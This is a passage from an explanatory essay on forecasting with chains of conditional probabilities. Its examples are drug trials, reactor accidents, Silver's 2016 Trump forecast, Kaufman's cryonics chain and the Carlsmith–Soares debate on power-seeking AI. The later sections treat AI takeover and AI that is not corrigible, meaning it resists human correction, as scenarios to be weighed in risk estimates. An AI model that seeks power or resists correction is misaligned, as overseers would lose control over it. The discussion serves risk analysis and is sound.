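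Such gaps can make the estimated success rate too low. Suppose that of 100 drugs in Phase 1, 40 go on to Phase 2, and 20 of these reach Phase 3. Another 10 go straight from Phase 1 to Phase 3. Half of the 30 drugs in Phase 3 win approval, so the true success rate is 15 percent. The phase-by-phase method treats a recorded Phase 2 trial as necessary, so it counts the 10 drugs that skipped Phase 2 as Phase 1 failures and gets 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10 percent.

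Wong and colleagues fill the gaps by assuming that a drug seen in a later phase passed all the earlier ones. The assumption is reasonable, but it can only add successes. A drug that failed in an unrecorded Phase 1 trial is missing from the data, so 13.8 percent may be somewhat too high. Earlier studies that multiplied phase rates from other databases got 10.4 and 9.6 percent. Even with very good data on every stage, a forecaster can therefore be uncertain about the overall probability by a factor of up to two.

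Approval rates also differ widely between kinds of drug. By the path-by-path method, 3.4 percent of cancer programs and 33.4 percent of programs for vaccines against infectious diseases end in approval. By the phase-by-phase method, the overall rate fell from 11.2 percent in 2005 to 5.2 percent in 2013 before recovering. The rates for different diseases largely rose and fell together, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign of some factor affecting the whole industry. It would therefore be a mistake for a company with ten drugs in development to treat their chances of approval as independent.

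The phases run in sequence, so their durations add up. The median trial lasts 1.6 years in Phase 1, 2.9 in Phase 2 and 3.8 in Phase 3. Wong and colleagues added up the phases for each type of disease and estimated a median time in trials of 5.9 to 7.2 years for diseases other than cancer, and 13.1 years for cancer.

### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Nuclear engineers use chains to estimate the frequency of accidents that are too rare to count at any one plant. They most often do this for core damage, in which the fuel overheats so badly that it could release dangerous amounts of radioactive material. This can happen if the plant loses power from the grid, its emergency generators fail, and its operators don't restore power in time. If the grid fails once in 20 years on average, the generators then fail 1 time in 1,000, and the operators then fail 1 time in 10, this route leads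 to core damage 5 times in a million years. The engineers multiply along each of thousands of such routes, then add the results to get the total frequency.

Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, collected recent predictions of accident rates for 61 US reactors. The predictions ranged from 4 in a million to 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year, with an average of 5 in 100,000. Estimates based on actual accidents worldwide are higher, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 1,000. One of the counts used for these estimates is six accidents in 15,400 years of reactor operation, a rate about eight times the average prediction.

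That comparison makes the predictions look less accurate than they were. Three of the six accidents happened at Fukushima in 2011, when a single tsunami disabled three reactors, so there were four separate events. The recent predictions also describe plants that owners had improved after earlier accidents. Studies from the mid-1990s put the average US reactor's risk of core damage at about 1 in 10,000 per year. At that rate, the chance of four or more events in 15,400 reactor-years is about 7 percent, compared with less than 1 percent at the recent rate. In the United States, ordinary water-cooled reactors had one core damage accident in about 3,840 reactor-years, at Three Mile Island in 1979. At the 1990s rate, the chance of at least one was about 32 percent.

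The US record is therefore compatible with the predictions. The world record suggests that they would be too low for the world's reactors, but nobody made them for that purpose. Siu and colleagues object that the global count treats all plants as interchangeable, although they differ in design, location and regulation, and have changed over the years. Their own figures are also very uncertain. In most of the older studies that gave a range for a plant, the top of the range was at least about ten times the bottom.

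Estimates for the individual stages have matched experience better than estimates of the total. According to Siu and colleagues, the failure rates that engineers used for pumps, valves and other components generally agree with what operators have since observed. Predictions for whole safety systems were reasonably consistent with experience in four of the five types that engineers compared, and there were too few data on the fifth. Where early studies relied on experts to estimate how often accident sequences begin, the estimates were too high.

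Missing routes are a more serious problem. The first major US study of reactor risk, finished in 1975, analyzed fires only cursorily, even though a fire that year had badly damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. Detailed fire models came later. Around 1990, French analysts found that a shut-down reactor can, in some conditions, be about as likely to suffer core damage as one at full power, and studies elsewhere then had to add shutdown accidents. Each omission made the total risk estimate a lower bound, even if the chains it included were accurate. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, consider this kind of analysis weakest at measuring the overall level of risk and recommend combining it with accident statistics.

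### What is missing for a new technology

Regulators set the stages a drug must pass, so developers know them in advance and can estimate the probability of passing each one from thousands of earlier drugs. They can then multiply these probabilities and compare the result with the share of drugs that reach the market. Nuclear engineers have few accidents to count, but they know the design of the plant, and pumps and generators fail often enough for them to estimate failure rates.

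Someone forecasting a new technology usually has none of this. The forecaster chose the list of stages, and most of them will happen once or never. The probabilities are judgments, and there are no earlier totals to expose an error shared by all of them. Multiplying is still correct, but errors in the judgments compound as they do in the six-stage example.

New types of reactor fall in between. The NRC expects larger uncertainties for them than for existing plants, since some of their components have no operating history. It lets analysts borrow data from other industries and use expert judgment to adjust for conditions such as higher temperatures. According to Siu and colleagues, the predicted rates of core damage for new designs run from 4 in 100 million to 2 in a million per reactor per year. Even at the highest rate, a hundred such reactors would have one accident every 5,000 years on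 average, so a long period without accidents could not show whether the prediction was right or ten times too low.

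## The multiple-stage fallacy: weak conditioning and middling probabilities

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the forecasting website FiveThirtyEight, published a chain made entirely of judgments about whether Donald Trump would win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* calls them the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Under heightened scrutiny, voters would start to look at the candidates' strengths and weaknesses. In the endgame, party leaders might do all they could to stop Trump. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance of surviving each stage. Scientific American's *Are Statistics Still Useful in Politics?* calculates the chance of surviving all six as 0.5 to the sixth power, which is 0.0156, or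 about 2 percent.

By the middle of March 2016, Trump had survived the first four stages. The remaining two, at 50 percent each, implied a 25 percent chance of the nomination. In prediction markets, people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities. Rothschild (2016), in *The prediction markets were right about Tuesday's primaries*, combined prices from several markets and got 74 percent on the morning of March 15 and 80 percent that night, after five states had voted. Trump became the nominee in July.

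The size of the gap depends on the day. Arbital gives the markets' probability as 75 percent in late March, but Trump's price was already falling by then. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reports that his price on the betting site PredictIt fell from 67 percent on March 25 to 44 percent on April 1. Trump neither passed nor failed another stage that week. All of these figures are above 25 percent, but 44 percent contradicts the chain much less than 80 percent does.

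### Silver's own account

Silver published a long postmortem in May 2016. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports him saying that the early forecasts were "subjective odds" written as percentages, not the output of a statistical model. The modern nomination process dates only from 1972, and Silver thought there was too little data to support a model. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump* reports that he also called the forecasts overconfident, but pointed out that a single event is little evidence of whether a probability was right. Earlier that spring he had told WNYC Studios that "hasn't happened in 12 tries" is much weaker evidence than "hasn't happened in a thousand games".

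Silver suggested that a better starting figure would have been 10 to 12 percent. He estimated it directly, without stages, from six or eight earlier candidates whom he considered comparable to Trump, none of whom won. If every possible success rate is equally likely at the outset, the probability of success on the next try after n straight failures is 1/(n + 2), or 1/8 after six failures and 1/10 after eight. In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, Wang (2016), who had forecast the race from polls alone, thought the new figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible. Wang doubted that Silver would have revised the old figure if Trump had lost.

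Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam (2016), in *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, complained that Silver had blamed his miss on politics and the difficulty of the problem rather than on the flaw in his model. According to Scientific American, they thought he had neglected the dependence between stages. The magazine itself states that Silver assumed the stages were independent. The better evidence against him is that his numbers implied Trump would still have only a 25 percent chance after coming through four stages. Silver's use of 50 percent for all six stages doesn't prove that he assumed independence, because a forecaster who conditions correctly might arrive at the same numbers.

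A decade later, in *How Trump conquered the Republican Party*, Silver called the forecast "the biggest mistake of my career". He had relied on a story about 2012, when insurgent candidates surged in the polls and then collapsed under scrutiny. He now thinks he should have spent more time considering what would happen if a populist had ten times the charisma of Rick Santorum, who lost in 2012. Such charisma would be a common cause of success at several stages, helping a candidate in Iowa, in the debates and at the convention.

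### The charge as a set of premises

The name "multiple-stage fallacy" comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, which first appeared on Facebook in March 2016. He had earlier called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the error of thinking that two things together are more probable than one of them alone, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that people who warn against it can make almost anything look improbable. His charge has five premises:

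1. A chain needs conditional probabilities, and people often multiply unconditional ones.
2. Even people who know this update too little when they merely imagine that the earlier stages have succeeded.
3. People overlook other routes to the outcome.
4. People avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so with enough stages the product for any event will be tiny.
5. A skeptic who wants a low answer is tempted to list more stages.

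Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should forecast in this way. Arbital quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology".

That conclusion is much stronger than the first premise can support. In response, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so multiplying correct conditional probabilities always gives the correct probability for the whole chain. Byrnes agrees that people make real mistakes when they use chains, above all by treating optional stages as required and by failing to condition, but he complains that many readers remember the fallacy's name and forget these mistakes. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post raised the same worry, asking whether the fallacy consists in breaking an event into stages or in doing it badly. If breaking an event into stages is itself the fallacy,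 a critic can dismiss a chain by counting its stages, without showing that any of its probabilities are wrong.

A forecaster can check for unconditional probabilities and correct them. The premises about imagined successes and middling numbers are more troubling, because they imply that even careful forecasters will get answers that are too low.

### A candidate who may be strong

A small model shows how much weak conditioning can matter. Suppose a candidate faces six stages and is either strong or weak. A strong candidate passes each stage with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.4, and the stages are independent given the candidate's type. The forecaster thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the candidate is strong.

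Seen from the start, the probability of passing any particular stage is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.45. Multiplying 0.45 by itself six times gives 0.8 percent. The correct calculation treats the two types separately:

0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ = 0.053 + 0.004 = 0.057

The candidate has a 5.7 percent chance, about seven times the naive answer. The chain rule gives the same result if the forecaster updates the probability that the candidate is strong after each success. By Bayes' rule, the first success raises that probability from 10 to 20 percent, because strong candidates account for 0.09 of the 0.45 chance of passing.

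| Stages passed | Probability that the candidate is strong | Probability of passing the next stage | Probability of passing all the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 45% | 5.7% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 13% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 25% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% | 44% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% | 64% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |

The six numbers in the third column multiply to 5.7 percent. After four successes, the candidate has a 64 percent chance of finishing, but the naive forecaster, still using 0.45 for each stage, estimates 20 percent. Silver's chain was in roughly this position in March 2016.

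A forecaster who knows to update can still update too little. For example, a forecaster who moves each probability only halfway from 0.45 to its correct value gets 2.4 percent for the whole chain, less than half the right answer, and gives a candidate who has passed four stages a 39 percent chance of finishing.

In the model, a low forecast in August can also be consistent with a high one in March. If the chance of a strong candidate is 3 percent instead of 10, the probability of the full chain is 2.0 percent, the same as Silver's rounded figure, and the probability of finishing after four successes is 45 percent, close to PredictIt's price on April 1. Arbital concedes that 2 percent may have been a reasonable advance forecast, and says the error was in the probabilities Silver gave to the last two stages.

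A forecaster who has thought of the common cause can estimate one chain for a strong candidate and another for a weak one, then average the two products with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, without having to imagine a series of surprises. Nearly all of the result comes from the strong-candidate case, so its 10 percent weight is the number most worth refining. This only helps with common causes the forecaster has thought of, and Silver, by his own account, had given too little thought to the one that mattered.

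### Updating on imagined successes

Yudkowsky's premise that people update too little on imagined successes is a psychological claim. He offers it tentatively and wonders whether the cause is some reverse form of hindsight bias. His evidence is the gap between the chain's implied 25 percent and the markets' 74 percent.

Silver's later forecasts fit the premise. Morris reports that in early January 2016 Silver was giving Trump a 12 or 13 percent chance. Iowa and New Hampshire had not yet voted, so at least four stages were left, and the chain implied a chance of at most 6 percent. After watching Trump survive the autumn, Silver gave him at least double the chance he had implied when he only imagined him surviving it. He did so even though, according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*, he had added a note to the original article in December saying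 that the hardest hurdles were still to come. But other news had also come in over those months, and this is one forecaster in one race.

Better conditioning would also have changed the original forecast less than the gap between 25 and 74 percent suggests. If the first four stages keep their 50 percent and the last two together get the market's 74 percent, the August 2015 forecast rises from 1.6 to 4.6 percent. With the 44 percent from April 1, it rises to 2.8 percent, so Trump would still have been a long shot in either case. Even 4.6 percent may be too high, because bettors in March knew how Trump had passed the four stages and who was left to oppose him. A forecaster in August had to average over all the ways Trump might pass them, including narrow escapes that would have left him weaker.

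Yudkowsky's other example was a chain by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the freezing of people at death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong and multiplied the chances of avoiding each. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example". Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) that he had used conditional probabilities. He had explained in a footnote to his original post that he estimated each risk assuming that nothing above it on the list had gone wrong. For example, the collapse of society and the bankruptcy of his cryonics company are closely related, so his figure for bankruptcy covered only the cases in which society survived.

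Kaufman concedes most of the point about imagined successes. He writes that it is hard to put yourself in the position of someone who has seen A, B and C happen and has fully absorbed the surprise. He had tried to do this when he assigned a low probability to the risk that simulating his brain would be too expensive, reasoning that a world that had come so far would probably have very cheap computers. He still considers the difficulty a real weakness of chains and a reason to trust them less.

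A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that Kaufman had probably updated too little on the success of earlier steps, though he wasn't wildly wrong. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 percent chance that the freezing and the long storage would both go well. If they did, the reason would probably be something other than luck, perhaps that cryonics had grown into a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also make it more likely that someone develops the technology for revival. This explanation acts like the strong candidate in the model, but with thirty risks there are too many possible explanations to consider individually, and some could even raise the later risks.

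Weak conditioning lowers the answer only when success at one stage makes success at the next more likely. If success makes the next stage less likely, as the expensive resin did for solar paint, a forecaster who updates too little gets too high an answer. The premise therefore holds only if common causes push the stages in the same direction, as at least one did in Silver's race.

Some evidence on this comes from expert reviewers of *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, who gave their own probabilities for its chain of six stages. A critic of chains converted these to log-odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of stages. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, meaning that reviewers who gave a high figure for one stage tended to give a high figure for the other. The critic attributes this to a few broad beliefs that affect many stages. Someone who thinks that society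 gives way to strong incentives, for example, will expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them. If companies do build them, a skeptic who expected otherwise should revise both that forecast and the broad belief behind it, though people find the broad belief much harder to revise.

If each correlation were as likely to be negative as positive, independently of the others, 13 or more would be positive 0.4 percent of the time. The critic says readers should give this almost no weight. The correlations are not independent, since a single difference in general pessimism between reviewers could produce all of them. The critic also left out one reviewer and divided another's combined figures among several stages, and admits that the result might not have appeared in the article if it had pointed the other way. Correlations between reviewers also show that people's outlooks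 differ, but a reviewer with a strong outlook can still condition correctly. A test for weak conditioning would have to compare reviewers' estimates for a later stage before and after an earlier one comes true.

The same critic has a better argument for expecting the error in disputes. A skeptic often builds a chain in response to someone else's much higher probability. If the first three stages then turn out as the other person expected, this is evidence that the other person understands the subject better, and the skeptic should raise the forecast for the fourth stage even without seeing why that stage is more likely. Similarly, an investor who loses money on three separate days by betting against the market on three unrelated companies has reason to hesitate before making a fourth such bet. A forecaster who considers only the facts of each stage will miss this kind of evidence.

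### Probabilities close to one

A forecaster who conditions perfectly can still go wrong by avoiding very high probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 90 percent probability of being true, and the forecaster divides it into 24 sub-claims that must all hold. Out of caution, the forecaster gives each one 95 percent, which sounds confident, but the product is 29 percent. To reach 90 percent, the forecaster would have to give each sub-claim about 99.6 percent, or odds of more than 200 to 1 instead of 19 to 1.

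| Number of sub-claims | Figure for each that gives 90% | Result if the reader says 95% for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.9% | 90% |
| 6 | 98.3% | 74% |
| 12 | 99.1% | 54% |
| 24 | 99.6% | 29% |

The cautious reader is right when there are two sub-claims, and the error is moderate when there are six. It becomes severe when the list is long and the reader treats 95 percent as a ceiling. A lower ceiling causes the same error with fewer sub-claims. Someone who never goes above 80 percent cannot get a product above 11 percent from ten sub-claims, however likely the event is.

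The correct conditional probabilities can be even closer to certainty if the stages share a cause. For example, suppose a jar contains beans of a single color, which is equally likely to be red, green or blue. The chance of drawing a hundred blue beans is one in three, because once the first is blue, the other 99 are certain to be. A reader who gives each of those 99 draws a 95 percent chance of being blue would put the chance of drawing a hundred blue beans at 0.2 percent.

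Yudkowsky thinks the danger is greatest for people who have read about overconfidence. They have learned that events given a 90 percent chance often happen less than nine times in ten, so they hesitate to write 90 percent. To show that Trump's last two stages needed such numbers, Yudkowsky split the market's 74 percent into a 90 percent chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80 percent chance of then winning the convention. Rothschild's figures from the night of March 15 divide Trump's chances differently, with the markets giving him a 64 percent chance of winning on the convention's first ballot and another 16 percent chance of winning after a deadlock, without a delegate majority. Although 64 percent is not extreme, a candidate with a majority of the delegates was almost sure to win, so the sixth stage, given the fifth, should have been given a probability near 100 percent instead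 of 50.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post saw no particular evidence that this happens often, and worried more about people who are overconfident because they trust crude models. A reply pointed out that the two worries are compatible. If the true probability of each stage is 99.6 percent, an estimate of 95 percent is underconfident, but multiplying many such estimates produces an overconfident forecast that the event won't happen.

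The tendency toward middling probabilities can also make a chain's final estimate too high. Suppose one stage has a true probability of 1 percent and five others have 99 percent, so the product is about 1 percent. A forecaster who never goes below 5 or above 95 percent gets 3.9 percent, about four times too high, because the fivefold increase at the hard stage outweighs the small decreases at the other five. Middling probabilities therefore lower the estimate when most stages are nearly certain, as in the 24-claim example, but can raise it when one stage is the main obstacle, as the weather was for solar paint.

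Kaufman agrees that forecasters must deliberately guard against middling numbers. In his example, a person gives a 50 percent chance each to a war, a war with Russia and a war with China. Unless the two wars could only happen together, the last two answers imply that the chance of some war is above 50 percent. His first cryonics chain had a similar fault. It had an "other" category under several headings, and together these gave a 75 percent chance of failure. Five such categories at 24 percent each would be enough. He later removed most of this, along with some steps he thought very likely to succeed. Yudkowsky still regarded the new version as a trick of unpacking.

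A chain needs only one catch-all stage, at the end. With several, the forecaster counts the same ignorance more than once.

The remaining premise is that skeptics add stages to get a lower answer. Scientific American calls Silver's choice of six arbitrary, and at 50 percent each, four stages would have given Trump a 6 percent chance and seven would have given him 0.8 percent. If the probabilities are correct, the number of stages doesn't matter, because a 50 percent stage split in two becomes, for example, two stages of about 71 percent each, which still multiply to 50 percent. A forecaster who assigns 50 percent to both halves lowers the forecast without having learned anything. A simple check would have been to estimate directly Trump's chance of winning if he reached the fifth stage. The last two stages implied 25 percent, so a much higher estimate would have exposed the problem in advance.

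Kaufman denies that motive influenced his own chain. He wanted cryonics to work, and he chose a threshold probability before he built the model. He says he would have signed up if the result had been above it. Choosing a threshold first doesn't prevent a forecaster from assigning middling probabilities, but it makes it harder to keep adding stages until the answer is convenient.

### How much two examples can show

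Yudkowsky's case that chains are generally biased rests on two examples, and only Silver's can be judged so far, because nobody yet knows whether the cryonics forecast is wrong. Events with a true probability of 2 percent happen one time in fifty, so Trump's win is weak evidence that Silver's method was faulty. It does favor a higher figure, since the win was five times as likely if the true probability was 10 percent than if it was 2 percent. The market prices are more informative than the win because they test the probability of the last two stages directly, but they still test only one chain.

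Selection weakens the evidence. If fifty commentators had each used a chain to give 2 percent to a different event, one of the events would happen on average even if every chain was right. People would remember the chain for that event and forget the other 49. Yudkowsky admits that he saw Silver's article too late to register his disagreement in advance.

Kaufman thinks that chains usually help. People have little to go on when they guess at a large, uncertain question, and listing the steps makes them consider what could fail. His main example is the conversion funnel, in which a company estimates the share of people who will complete each step toward a purchase and multiplies the shares. In his experience, these estimates are fairly accurate and much better than guessing the overall rate directly, though he gives no figures. Funnels also resemble drug trials more than cryonics, because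 a company can often measure how many visitors go from one page to the next, and the measured share is already conditional on the earlier steps. The success of funnel estimates supports the multiplication, which is not in dispute, but it is little evidence that people can judge conditional probabilities for things they have never seen.

In the discussion of Kaufman's own Facebook post, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the tournament's top forecasters used chains all the time. A comment under Yudkowsky's post quotes the remark. This example is closer to the disputed case, since superforecasters work mostly from judgment. But the remark doesn't compare their chains with their direct estimates, so the chains may have helped, or the forecasters may have been good enough to succeed despite them.

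Kaufman ended by asking for more examples, successes as well as failures. A fair collection would have to include chains that people published before they knew the result. If a hundred chains correctly put unrelated events at 2 percent each, about two of the events should happen, and the chance of six or more would be less than 2 percent. Six would therefore be good evidence that chains of this kind give probabilities that are too low.

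## Alternative routes and the choice of which outcome to break into steps

The last stage of Silver's chain, the endgame, was a fight at the party convention, which never took place because Trump already had enough delegates to win. Arbital uses this as an example of Yudkowsky's premise that people overlook other routes to the outcome. Trump needed to win a convention fight only if he arrived without a majority, so on this reading Silver had listed an optional stage as a necessary one. In March 2016, before the convention, Yudkowsky thought missing routes were not critical to Silver's error, though he had often seen them matter in other chains.

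Trump's 80 percent chance in the betting markets on the night of March 15 was the sum of his chances of winning on the first ballot and of winning after a deadlock. Adding the two is correct because he could not win by both routes.

### Adding up the routes

For routes that exclude one another, the formula is

P(outcome) = P(route 1) + P(route 2) + P(route 3) + ...

Each term is the product of its own chain. If several routes can succeed together, the forecaster has to correct for the overlap, as in the network with two paths. For three routes, the formula becomes

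P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(A and B) − P(A and C) − P(B and C) + P(A and B and C)

The last term adds back the cases in which all three routes succeed, because the first six terms count those cases three times and then subtract them three times. Suppose each route has a 30 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 90 percent if no two can succeed together, 66 percent if they are independent and 30 percent if they all succeed or fail together.

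A forecaster can avoid the correction by defining the routes so that they don't overlap. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does this for human extinction or permanent disempowerment:

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Here p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives and p₂ the probability that AI then takes over. After a takeover, people are safe only if the AI is both well aligned (its goals suit them) and corrigible (it lets them correct it). The probability that it is not well aligned is p₃, and the probability that it is not corrigible is p₄. The factor (1 − p₃) limits the second route to cases where the first failure hasn't happened. If AI takes over with probability 0.4, p₃ is 0.3 and p₄ is 0.2, the total is 0.12 + 0.056, or about 18 percent. Leaving out the factor would give 20 percent.

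The split can also be much coarser. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into those that involve a specified civilization-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. A chain that includes the catastrophe as a step gives the probability of only the first group, which is part of the total.

An omitted route matters most when it bypasses an unlikely stage. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that homeowners are willing to apply solar paint themselves, whether or not builders are. The probability that somebody will apply it rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but the forecast rises only from 0.059 to 0.062, because the paint still has to survive the weather. Repainting every third year quadrupled the forecast by bypassing the weather stage. Kaufman defended his cryonics chain on similar grounds. Doctors might revive a frozen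 body physically instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, but he gave that less than a 0.1 percent chance because the chemicals that protect the tissue are so toxic. If he was right that the main route had no significant alternatives, a single chain was enough.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that his chain leaves out some routes even to the kind of catastrophe it covers. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without the strong incentives that one of his stages requires, or deploy them by accident. To account for such cases, he would add a percentage point or two to his estimate of about 5 percent. But he also warns that a forecaster who compresses an argument into very few premises, or estimates the conclusion directly, may not notice how many things have to be true.

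### Two chains for the same question

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low and partly blames the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each stage a middling probability. If they give each of n stages about 50 percent, the product is about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. If they break survival into n stages instead, they get about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of survival, with the remaining probability on catastrophe.

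| Number of stages, each at 50% | Chance of catastrophe if catastrophe needs every stage | Chance of catastrophe if survival needs every stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

With three stages, the odds of catastrophe are 1 to 7 in one column and 7 to 1 in the other, a 49-fold difference.

Carlsmith had tried to guard against such effects in an appendix, where he shortened the argument to three stages and also restated it as an argument that people will be fine. Soares thinks the shorter version helps a little, but he suspects that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent mostly reflects the number of stages. He notes that it lies between 1.6 percent, the result of guessing 50 percent at each of six stages, and 12.5 percent, the result for three stages. This is weak evidence, since a careful estimate could also fall in that range, and Carlsmith's six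 figures are not all close to 50 percent.

Soares makes a better argument about the positive version, which says that people will be fine if any one of the stages fails. This is the same chain with its probability subtracted from one. If the guess for each stage is near 50 percent, the chance of survival comes out near (2ⁿ − 1)/2ⁿ, or 63/64 for six stages. A 95 percent chance of survival calculated this way is therefore not an independent check on a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

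A real check, Soares says, would be a chain for survival. He gives an example in which humanity reaches 2070 alive only if three conditions hold:

1. There are at least 20 years to prepare.
2. The technical problem of alignment turns out to be fairly easy.
3. The research culture takes alignment seriously and competently.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent to the three conditions for survival. Multiplying these gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival, which leaves a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe. Soares says these are not his numbers. He wants Carlsmith to reconcile a chain for catastrophe with a chain for survival, and fears that the final figure depends mainly on which outcome Carlsmith chose to break into steps.

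### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith answers that some claims really do require many things to be true. His example is a prediction that you will win the lottery and shortly afterward, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A forecaster should split that claim into parts and multiply their probabilities. A detailed forecast of how some technology will develop over the next five years may also require many things to be true, though less obviously. A rule against long chains, or in favor of counting routes, would therefore give wrong answers for such claims. Carlsmith thinks each argument has a "true conjunctiveness", and that the forecaster's task is to find a breakdown that neither understates nor overstates it.

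He considers three stages close to the minimum for AI risk: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be uncertain about each for largely separate reasons, so he doesn't think that three stages, or his own six, stretch the argument artificially. He also doubts that he has missed much by leaving out other routes. Almost any story of AI taking power involves enormous damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and he doesn't think the cases that escape his other premises make up close to half of the risk.

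Carlsmith agrees with much of the criticism about common causes. If several stages depend on one underlying fact, he says, a good breakdown should make that fact a premise. For Trump, the premise might be that he was a really effective campaigner, and the forecaster would average over the cases where he was and wasn't, as with the strong or weak candidate. For AI, Carlsmith suggests that common causes could include a very fast rise in capabilities and civilization's general incompetence. He sees no such link between how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives, though learning about one might still change a person's view of the other, for instance by showing that Yudkowsky is right about AI in general.

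Carlsmith replied that the survival chain's three conditions are not strictly necessary. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that is not especially competent might still solve a fairly easy problem. The 22.5 percent is therefore the probability that all three conditions hold, not the probability of survival. He still found the example helpful, and said he wanted to try arguments built around common causes, in which some risk remains even when a premise is false.

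Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive, requiring several things together, and others disjunctive, requiring only one of several, but he still thought the argument for survival was conjunctive. The exchange doesn't settle which number is right, but it narrows the disagreement. Carlsmith's objection to the survival chain is the same as the third premise of the multiple-stage fallacy, and anyone who accepts it there must also apply it to the catastrophe chain.

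### Survival as a state to be reached

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, makes a related argument using board games. Good players look for win conditions, positions from which they can be fairly confident of winning. Lifland thinks AI forecasts should likewise start from a secure end state, in which well-aligned systems exist and there is almost no chance that anyone will build a misaligned one that ruins things. An intermediate position might also be enough, such as one where the leading developers agree to slow down while safer AI systems help to detect dangerous ones.

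He expects a chain for catastrophe to mislead readers because it prompts them to ask whether one particular system would take over. They should instead ask whether the world will reach a point where no developer anywhere deploys a system that takes over. If that point is hard to reach, some stages of the catastrophe chain deserve very high probabilities, which readers are reluctant to give.

The length of the forecast matters too. If the world never becomes secure, survival requires avoiding disaster every year, which is itself a long chain. An annual risk of 0.1 percent leaves a 96 percent chance of surviving 45 years but only a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand.

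Carlsmith replied that focusing on the best outcomes would make the question too broad, because the forecast would have to cover people misusing well-aligned AI, mediocre futures without any catastrophe, and dangers unrelated to AI. He accepted that a state in which nobody deploys systems that disempower humanity is important, and that his report could have said more about it. Lifland answered that which states are stable enough to avoid obvious catastrophes is a separate question from which are best. Carlsmith's objection does not apply to this narrower version of Lifland's proposal.

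Thomas Larsen, another AI safety researcher, observes that good outcomes are also highly conjunctive, because the failure of one of Carlsmith's conditions isn't enough to produce a good outcome. If alignment is easy but requires some extra computing power, companies that use the extra power may lose out to companies that don't. Someone might also use well-aligned AI to set up a dictatorship. Larsen prefers a tree in which both success and disaster depend on several conditions. A commenter objected that such a dictatorship isn't a failure of alignment. That is correct, so such cases lower the probability of a good future but not the probability of surviving a misaligned takeover. Part of the apparent disagreement over the number of conditions is therefore about which outcome to forecast.

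### Too many routes

A forecaster who corrects for missing routes can commit the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, which is making an outcome look likely by listing many routes to it and slightly overestimating the probability of each. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 10 percent and 24 independent routes lead to it, each with a probability of 0.44 percent. A forecaster who thinks any estimate below 5 percent is overconfident gives each route 5 percent. The estimated chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71 percent, although each route's estimate is off by less than five percentage points. If the true 10 percent were instead spread over 12 routes, giving each 5 percent would produce an estimate of 46 percent.

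Adding the 24 estimates would give 120 percent, which is obviously wrong. But people seldom write the numbers down. They say that something could happen in many ways, and the listener overestimates how likely it is.

Ignoring common causes makes this error worse. *AI doom is not only disjunctive* argues that the risk from any single AI project is conjunctive because at least four conditions must all hold, including that the developers fail to align the system and that it gets access to real-world resources. If each of four conditions has a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, the risk from one project is about 6 percent. For twenty independent projects, the chance of at least one disaster would be 72 percent. If all twenty depend on the same facts about how AI works, that chance could be as low as 6 percent.

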